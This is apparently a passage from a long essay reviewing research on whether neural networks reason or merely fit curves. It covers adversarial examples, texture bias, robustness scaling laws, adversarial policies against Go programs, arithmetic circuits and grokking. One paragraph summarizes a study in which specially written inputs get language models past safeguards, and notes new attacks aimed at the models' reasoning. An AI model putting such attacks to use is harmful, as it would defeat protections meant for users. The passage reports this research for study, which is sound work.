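Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, found adversarial examples on the surface where the data lie, so leaving that surface cannot fully explain them. Their data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points to classify them by sphere made no errors on 20 million new ones.

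An attack that moved points along the inner sphere nevertheless found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a randomly chosen point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is a fact about spheres and does not depend on the network. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Even if a network gathers all its errors into a single cap around one pole, the cap must reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues showed that the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

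Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million gives 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Ten thousand times fewer errors thus only double the distance.

If real images behaved like this, ordinary, rare mistakes would be enough to give any learner adversarial examples, so these examples would not be specific evidence of curve fitting. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves the related result that if a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional space, nearly every point in it lies close to the class's boundary.

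Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry therefore does not force errors on MNIST to be so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that geometry is probably not a sufficient explanation for real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere.

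P1 weakens the argument further. The formula gives a distance of 0.006 for a sphere in 150,528 dimensions but 0.35 for one in 43. So if photographs really have few dimensions, errors along their surface need not be very close.

The experiment also bears on P4, because Gilmer and colleagues tried a second network whose units squared their inputs. Its boundary was always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), given by

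α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The network separates the spheres perfectly if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. With a fresh supply of examples throughout training, the network found such a solution. With only a million examples, most of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the range. On a typical point, the coefficients that were too large and those that were too small cancelled out, so the network made no errors in 20 million tests. In another run, the researchers started the network with every coefficient in the correct range, and training moved many of them out again, because doing so slightly reduced the average loss.

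So a network that can represent the exact rule may learn either that rule or something that agrees with it on almost every example, and held-out accuracy could not distinguish the two.

### Patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the patterns attackers exploit may be real predictors of the correct label. They define a feature as any measurable property of an image. A feature is useful if it predicts the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change allowed. Ears are fairly robust evidence of a cat. A faint pattern spread across thousands of pixels might predict "cat" just as well in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing. Standard training rewards robust and non-robust features equally if they predict the label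 equally well.

To test this, they built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a random class, say "cat" for a picture of a dog, and altered the picture slightly until the network classified it as a cat.
3. They relabelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
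5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. The cat pictures it trained on were labelled "cat" only by chance, so it must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations.

In a second, harder version, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled every picture of one class as the same other class, for example all dogs as cats, instead of choosing classes at random. A network that relied on visible shapes would then call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7%.

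These results seem to strengthen P2 in one way and weaken it in another. The network finds patterns that hold across the data and applies them correctly to new photographs, so its success is not simply recall. But the patterns depend on the source of the photographs and fail once someone breaks the link between pattern and object. Pearl's complaint about association applies here more directly than Chollet's about distance.

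Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment without hidden features. In their account, the attack moves each cat picture down through the boundary, and the moved picture is labeled guacamole. The new network therefore has to put its boundary above the moved cats. If that boundary is still below the cats' original positions, the original cats stay on the "cat" side. The reverse happens with guacamole. The new boundary ends up close to the old one, and the new network classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

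Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the two accounts may be compatible, but Ilyas and colleagues better explain transfer, the finding that the same altered image often fools networks with different designs, trained separately. This is to be expected if the networks found the same faint patterns in the data. Shamir and colleagues call transfer their main open problem.

Hidden features do not explain every adversarial example either. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples that Nakkiran constructed to avoid predictive patterns, and networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden patterns are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should be able to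 learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns may be less alien than they seem, because a network might respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Texture and shape

Texture is a more visible example of a useful pattern that people rely on less. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually named the shape, but standard convolutional networks tended to name the texture. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so the networks' high accuracy had hidden this difference. When the researchers replaced the textures in the training pictures with random painting styles, the network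 they trained relied much more on shape.

Larger models have narrowed this gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported a network that chose the shape in 87% of such conflicts, compared with 96% for people. This is evidence against the simplest version of P5, since the network classified unusual pictures more like people do without anyone building in a rule about shape. The cause is less certain, because the model also had a newer architecture and far more training data than the early convolutional networks.

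A network that prefers shape to texture can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Texture tests use obvious conflicts between shape and texture that aren't tuned to a particular network, whereas an attacker searches for any weakness the network still has.

### How much scale a smooth fit needs

Theory gives one reason to expect larger networks to be more robust. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) studies how steep a function must be to fit noisy data closely. It measures steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is low, an attacker who changes the image slightly cannot change the output much.

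For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p weights, they proved that, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for how closely the model fits the noise,

Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(nd / p)

Fitting n examples in d dimensions takes only about n weights, but a function with that few weights must have a steepness of about √d somewhere. Keeping it gentle everywhere takes about nd weights. The argument is roughly that a gentle function in many dimensions stays close to its average almost everywhere, so any one such function is extremely unlikely to match random noise in the labels. To include one that does, a model must be able to represent an enormous number of functions, which takes many weights.

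The law requires the inputs to be distributed roughly like a high-dimensional sphere or bell curve. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this condition and obtains a weaker bound of about √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have since extended the law to common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to models with several outputs and to examples that are not independent.

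Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they describe as highly speculative. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly one to ten million weights. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at three million.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggested a minimum of 10 to 100 billion weights, when networks trained to be robust had at most about a billion. Their estimate assumes an effective dimension of around a thousand or more. With the estimate of 43 by Pope and colleagues, the same calculation gives 14 million × 43, or about 600 million weights. Existing networks already had that many and were not robust. Bubeck and Sellke warn that the usual estimates of dimension may not be the right ones for their law. The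 law also sets only a minimum size, so a network above it may still not be robust.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Measurements are less encouraging than the theory. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic training images. They measured it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses. Their best network reached about 74%, a record at the time, on a dataset where ordinary accuracy is close to 100%.

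They estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, which would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips then available running for about 3,000 years. Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

In a small study by the same researchers, people agreed with the original labels on these images about 90% of the time. The researchers attribute the other 10% to images that the attack had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. Networks should therefore be measured against a target of about 90%, because some of their apparent errors come from faulty labels in the test.

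This partly supports P5. Scale improves robustness, and the predicted ceiling is human performance, so these formulas do not show that curve fitting must fall short of it. But the improvement is extremely slow for a task that people do easily, on pictures only 32 pixels wide. The networks also train on adversarial examples within the same limit as the test, and these examples cover the space around each photograph much as rotated copies cover the space of angles.

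### More time to think

Ollikka and colleagues found that people need time to recognise objects in odd poses, so extra computation at answer time might also help models resist attacks. In language models, specially written inputs can get past safeguards. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which write a long chain of thought before answering, resist attacks. As the models spent more computation on an answer, many of the attacks succeeded less often, in some cases almost never. The models had received no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about what kind of attack to expect. There were important exceptions, and the researchers also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

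*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the results are mixed because extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. In its experiments, extra computation helped most in models that adversarial training had already made fairly robust, and differences in model size did not account for this. If that is right, thinking longer extends what a model has learned to recognise but does not replace it, so a chain of thought cannot correct a picture that the model has misread. The explanation is a weaker form of P3, in which the training data must cover the parts of a problem but not every combination of them.

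### Can people be fooled too?

If adversarial examples can fool people too, then being fooled by them cannot show that a system doesn't reason. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered images so that they fooled several networks at once, then showed them to people for a fraction of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong class.

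Later studies removed the time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even though neither looked like a cat. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design changes that could strongly alter which category people saw. These changes were modest, though larger than those that fool an ordinary network.

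These experiments show that human vision also responds to faint patterns, including some that networks use. They do not show that people are equally fragile, since people showed only a slight preference between two pictures, while a network can call a dog an ostrich with near certainty. However, the comparison favours people because an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would affect a network's loss, but nobody can do this for a brain. The images that would most mislead human vision may therefore remain undiscovered.

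Attacks on image classifiers are limited evidence about reasoning, because recognising a dog at a glance is perception, which few people would call reasoning even in a human. A better test would be a task that requires planning, with an attack that is easy to see.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

One example comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a deep network with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, and it plays far better than any human.

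Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won nearly all its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and a skilled human could learn it and win without a computer's help.

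Every stone in this attack is visible, every move is legal, and a child can learn the rule for capture. People who understand that rule can apply it to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo had apparently learned to estimate which groups are safe in the kinds of positions that arose in its own games, but had not learned a procedure that works for every shape. This is close to what P3 and P4 predict, and it happened in a system that most people would have said was reasoning about the game.

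It also tests the exception that Chollet makes for systems that search. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced its losses but did not eliminate them at practical settings. The search uses the network to select which continuations to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions, so a systematic error in the network can cause errors in the whole system.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on hand-built examples of the attack, another trained against a succession of new attackers, and a third with a vision Transformer in place of the convolutional network. Some of these programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other forms of the same ring strategy. The programs trained on examples of rings had learned to handle those rings, but they still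 had not learned the rule that covers all rings.

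## Whether networks learn exact procedures

According to P4, a deep network cannot learn discrete procedures, such as the rule for capturing stones in Go, either because a smooth curve cannot represent them or because training cannot find them. Researchers can test these two claims separately using arithmetic and simple logic, because everyone agrees on the correct procedure and a computer can generate as many problems as needed.

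### Adding two numbers

*Deep Learning with Python* reports that language models are about 70% accurate at addition without a calculator, and more accurate when the digits are more common. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports scores for several models from that year at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, which control the length of a model's chain of thought. It counts an answer as correct if the first 15 significant digits are right.

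| Model | Addition, lowest | Addition, highest | Multiplication, lowest | Multiplication, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Chollet's figure is therefore about right when models answer more or less immediately, but too low when the same models write out their working.

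In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 addition problems at every length from one to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Only one model could run code. The accuracy of the other six, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of error accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. An answer to 11 + 19 that starts with a 2 is an example. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors behave roughly like independent accidents. If the model slips on each close carry with probability p, then

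chance of a correct sum with n close carries = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. A model that gets one in 20 close carries wrong would get 46% of such sums right.

The errors look more like slips in long addition than guesses between remembered sums. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many to memorize, and blending two known sums would produce wrong digits throughout the answer. Lower accuracy on longer sums is also consistent with occasional slips, since each extra digit is another chance to make one.

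But some of the errors are not ones a child would make. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits, with one or two left over at the end if the length is not a multiple of three. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when no digits were left over. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, it usually shifted one of them by three digits. The way these models add therefore depends on how the digits are grouped, unlike long addition.

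Carrying may also be less of an obstacle than Chollet suggests. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.7% to 99.6% on two-digit problems and lower accuracies on four- and six-digit problems. For numbers of a given length, though, accuracy did not fall steadily as carry chains got longer.

### A correct solution that training missed

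In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can represent an exact procedure and whether the same network learns it from data. Their problems are small logic exercises. One might state that Alice is happy, that happy people are kind, and that people who are both happy and kind are calm, and then ask whether Alice is calm. The adjectives' ordinary meanings don't help, so the only way to be sure of the answer is to apply the rules to the known facts, add whatever follows, and repeat. This takes two steps in the example and up to six in the test problems.

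Zhang and colleagues used BERT, an older Transformer with 12 layers, and first chose its weights by hand. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies the rules once. They proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem of this type that needs up to n − 2 steps, so a network can represent this procedure. Their hand-built version scored 100% on problems of up to ten steps.

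Next they trained an ordinary BERT on hundreds of thousands of examples, which they generated in two ways. In one, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In the other, they chose at random which statements should be true, then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps a problem requires.

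| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

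A network that had learned the procedure would solve the problems equally well however they were generated. BERT had instead learned statistical shortcuts, one of which relies on the number of rules. Adding a rule never invalidates a proof, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for most problems with more than 40 rules. Rebalancing the data could remove this clue, but the researchers argue that there are countless others, some very complicated, and that nobody could remove them all at once.

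The shortcuts come from logic itself, not from careless data collection, so this is strong evidence for the learning half of P4. The evidence is limited, however, because BERT was trained only on final answers and had to produce its own in a single pass, without being able to write out intermediate conclusions.

### Multiplication from familiar pieces

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on long multiplication, which can be broken into one-digit operations. For 7 × 49, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, covering most problems up to a certain size. It was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on fully worked solutions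 and let it write down the intermediate steps.

Dziri and colleagues also found that the partial calculations needed for problems the model got right had appeared in its training data far more often than those needed for problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model matches pieces it has seen before and does not apply a general method. The model's written steps also support this conclusion. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a problem size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers followed steps that contained at least one error. The model evidently had another way to reach the answer and did not rely entirely on the steps it wrote.

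The link between familiar pieces and correct answers is only a correlation, but Dziri and colleagues add a theoretical argument that does not depend on it. If each step can fail independently, errors accumulate, so with a 1% chance of error per step, a hundred-step procedure succeeds only 37% of the time. The argument assumes a fixed error rate and little chance of recovering from a mistake. It would apply equally to a person working by hand who never checks their work, and it doesn't rule out a network that has a much lower error rate or rereads its work.

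Newer models are better at multiplication but still have limits. In 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 solved 55% and 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90% of these without any written reasoning, but that frontier models still can't do five-digit multiplication this way. P5 would predict this for a single quick answer. GPT-5 is much more accurate when it writes out its reasoning, which is harder to reconcile with P5 because the weights stay the same.

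### Addition on a clock face

The best counterexample to P4 comes from a much smaller network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around like hours on a clock, starting again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes before 6 or that the symbols stood for quantities.

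They then worked out from the weights what the trained network computes. It places each number on a circle, with the number a at the angle w·a, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. A network can't simply add the angles, because it stores each position as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine. But two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

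cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network's attention and its hidden units carry out these multiplications approximately. The last step gives every possible answer c a score by comparing its position with the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Here, that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer. On an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, 9 + 5 becomes 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees. The hour at 60 degrees is 2, which scores cos(0) = 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score cos(30°), or about 0.87.

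With 113 hours, neighbouring hours are much closer together. On a single circle, the best wrong answers would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, so a small inaccuracy could give one of them the highest score. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. All five scores peak together only at the right answer. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

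Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. Replacing the network's output with a weighted sum of the five cosines also lowered the loss. Together, these results are very strong evidence that the network uses this formula.

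The way the network arrived at the formula is almost as interesting. It soon got every training example right while doing badly on the rest of the table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen entries rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the change was more gradual than it looked:

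- For about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training entries and made no use of the frequencies.
- From then until about 9,400 passes, the circles took shape while accuracy on unseen entries stayed low, because the memorised answers still interfered.
- Over the next 5,000 or so passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen entries shot up.

Weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks all the weights a little, pushed the networks to switch. Once both solutions fitted the training data, the circles needed smaller weights than thousands of separately memorised examples. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

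The network also has to be able to form new features. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) notes that infinitely wide networks whose measure of similarity between inputs stays fixed during training do not grok these tasks. Perin and Deny used this idealisation to predict failures on rotated digits, but it leaves out the feature learning that happened here.

Every step of this computation is smooth, and the numbers lie on curves, yet the result is an exact discrete rule, which gradient descent found from less than a third of the table. This refutes both halves of P4 as a general statement. Chollet could fairly say that the network has learned a manifold and interpolates along it. But then interpolation along a manifold can amount to carrying out a procedure, so P4 no longer follows from P2.

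However, the rule covers only that table. The network has no symbol for 113 or anything above it, and it cannot add modulo 114. A child who has learned to add can handle larger numbers. Each of the network's 113 numbers appeared dozens of times in the training data, and the test entries only paired them in new ways. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also notes that the trigonometric method is specific to modular addition, though its analysis extends to some related operations. Long multiplication has no such compact geometric form, which may be one reason Dziri and colleagues saw no grokking there. They trained one model for 60 passes over its data, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems. Nanda's network needed thousands of passes, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

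### What large language models do inside

Researchers have found messier mechanisms in general-purpose language models, which are not trained to master a single addition table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers small enough to be single tokens. They found that about 200 hidden units per layer, roughly 1.5% of the units in each layer, account for most of the models' performance on these problems. Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. For example, one becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range.

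No single unit determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one unit makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results ending in 8, and a third for results from 155 to 165. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they sorted 91% of the most important units into types like these. Switching off the units of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted its pattern, and by less on other problems.

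They also looked for a point in training at which a better method replaced the heuristics, as happened with modular addition. They found none in Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training. The heuristics appeared early and grew steadily. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant heuristics, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

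Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same kind of computation quite differently. They studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a straight line, which corresponds to its size, and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix.

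On the circle of 10, the numbers 27 and 37 share a position because they end in the same digit. To add 27 and 35, the model starts at 7 on that circle and moves 5 steps to reach 2. The circle of 100 places the answer near 62, and the line separates 62 from 162. In GPT-J, the middle layers combine the helices for the two numbers into one for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the model's internal state with their fitted helix, which preserved most of the information the model needed to add, whereas a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not.

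The two accounts may describe the same mechanism. A unit that responds to results ending in 8 detects one position on the circle of 10, and a unit that responds to results from 150 to 180 detects a segment of the line. Nikankin and colleagues regard such circles as only part of the mechanism, and the helix explains some other tasks, such as whole-number division, less well.

In either description, the procedure is an approximation. GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. GPT-J also switches to a noticeably different representation at 100, as if it had learned numbers one region at a time. So these models learned the right kind of geometry, but without the precision of Nanda's network. More precise addition would have reduced their training loss far less, because sums are a tiny part of the text they learn to predict. Both studies cover modest-sized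 models that answer in one step and read several digits as one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read digits one at a time might work differently.

Nobody set out to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, where to break lines in fixed-width text, but it learned a procedure that uses curved geometry. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes how the procedure works. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to track how many characters each token adds. The paper found that it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions, and represents the line width in a similar way. Parts of the network rotate one curve against the other to compute how much room is left. The model then compares that with the length of the next word and starts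 a new line if the word will not fit.

Here the network uses the manifold to count, subtract and compare, although these are discrete steps that, according to P4, a geometric transformation handles badly. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using far fewer dimensions than giving each count its own.

### Predicting orbits without the law

A network can also make accurate predictions without learning the rule a scientist would look for. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer on simulated planets until it could predict their orbits well. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the planet's mass and its sun's mass, and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the model had predicted the orbits using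 something like this law, it should have needed only a few examples to produce correct forces for new solar systems.

The researchers used a program to search for a simple formula that matched the forces the model produced. The formula it found looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The model seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb for separate groups of cases.

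The result supports Pearl's complaint at least as much as Chollet's, because a model without the law of gravitation would have no good way to work out what happens if someone doubles the mass of a star halfway through an orbit. But the result does not rule out that the network learned some other exact procedure. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that had learned Kepler's geometry could predict positions very well without representing force. In modular addition, by contrast, any method that fits the whole table must give the same answers as the correct rule.

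### Longer problems than in training

Researchers usually test whether a network has learned a procedure by giving it inputs longer than those used in training, because a procedure such as long addition has the same steps for five digits as for five thousand. Success on these longer inputs is called length generalization, and transformers are poor at it by default. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that accuracy on addition falls from nearly perfect to random guessing as soon as the numbers exceed the training length, and that the available remedies extend the range by a factor of two or three at most. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports that large extensions are hard to achieve reliably, even after careful tuning.

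Much of the difficulty comes from the positions of the digits. In 4357+8936, each digit of the first number is five characters before its partner in the second. With 100-digit numbers, the partners are 101 characters apart. A network that has learned to pair digits five characters apart will add the wrong digits in these longer sums, which is the misalignment error that Bie and colleagues saw.

On some tasks, networks do generalize to inputs longer than those they were trained on. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) restates a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that a Transformer can do this if a sufficiently simple RASP program solves the task. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations a Transformer can perform. A method that is short for a person to describe may need a long RASP program, so the conjecture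 predicts failure on some tasks that people find easy. Even when a simple program exists, the conjecture does not guarantee that any particular trained network will generalize.

Another approach gives the network an external memory to store its intermediate work. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained two kinds of recurrent model, Mamba and an LSTM, to use such a memory with pointers that move from digit to digit. The models learned from worked demonstrations of long addition with five-digit numbers. They then added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without error.

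That is 200 times the length of the training problems, and it depends on making every step resemble one seen in training. At each column, the model needs only two digits and the carry from the previous column, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Short problems cover all of them many times. A longer problem only requires the model to repeat the step more often. The 2026 paper on low-precision Transformers used a similar idea for Sudoku, with a chain of thought that the model periodically summarises. Each segment stays about as long as in training, while the total length of the reasoning varies by orders of magnitude.

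This result is partly due to the researchers, who chose the memory and demonstrated the algorithm, so the model did not discover long addition for itself. Xu and colleagues similarly helped their graph network by building the minimum operation into it. GPT-3 also trained on worked solutions but still failed on larger multiplications, probably because it had to find the relevant digits in an ever longer text, whereas the pointers gave the addition model the digits it needed.

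### Are manifolds and procedures opposites?

The addition result is consistent with every premise of the curve-fitting argument except P4. The network inside the loop is a curve fitted to data, and it is reliable because the data cover its 200 cases densely. Yet the whole system follows a procedure that stays correct on inputs far longer than any it trained on, which meets the definition of reasoning given at the start. P3 therefore does not prevent a system from solving problems unlike those in its training data, as long as it can break them into steps that resemble that data.

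A manifold is a shape on which a network arranges its internal states, and a procedure is a sequence of operations on those states. A mechanical adding machine has wheels that turn smoothly, but it adds exactly because each wheel clicks into one of ten positions, which removes any small error before the next step can build on it. In Nanda's network, the wide gap between the best score and the second best keeps small errors from changing the answer. A language model that writes out its working removes small errors each time it chooses a token.

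Rounding to the nearest digit cannot fix an error large enough to produce the wrong digit. To get 99% of 1,000-digit sums right, a system that never checks its work can get only about one column in 100,000 wrong. Training often falls short of that precision when a shortcut or a patchwork of heuristics already gives a low loss. Weight decay pushed the modular arithmetic network to the required precision, and worked demonstrations did the same for the recurrent models, but training on ordinary text pushes a language model toward it much more weakly.

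## Altered versions of familiar problems

Long addition tests whether a language model can repeat familiar steps without error. Researchers can also alter a problem that models usually get right, either by changing names or numbers but keeping the logic, or by changing one condition so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A model that follows a correct procedure should do about as well on the altered version, provided it takes no more steps. If P3 is right, errors should increase with a problem's unfamiliarity rather than its difficulty. Chollet makes the strongest form of this prediction in *Deep Learning with Python*, where he says a language model's success depends entirely on how familiar a problem is, regardless of its complexity.

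### Steel, feathers and Alice's sisters

"Which is heavier, a kilo of steel or a kilo of feathers?" is a well-known trick question, and the answer is that they weigh the same. Chollet reports that for a few months after its release, ChatGPT also answered "the same" when asked about 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers. The altered question is easier because it contains no trick, but the model repeated the answer that usually follows those words.

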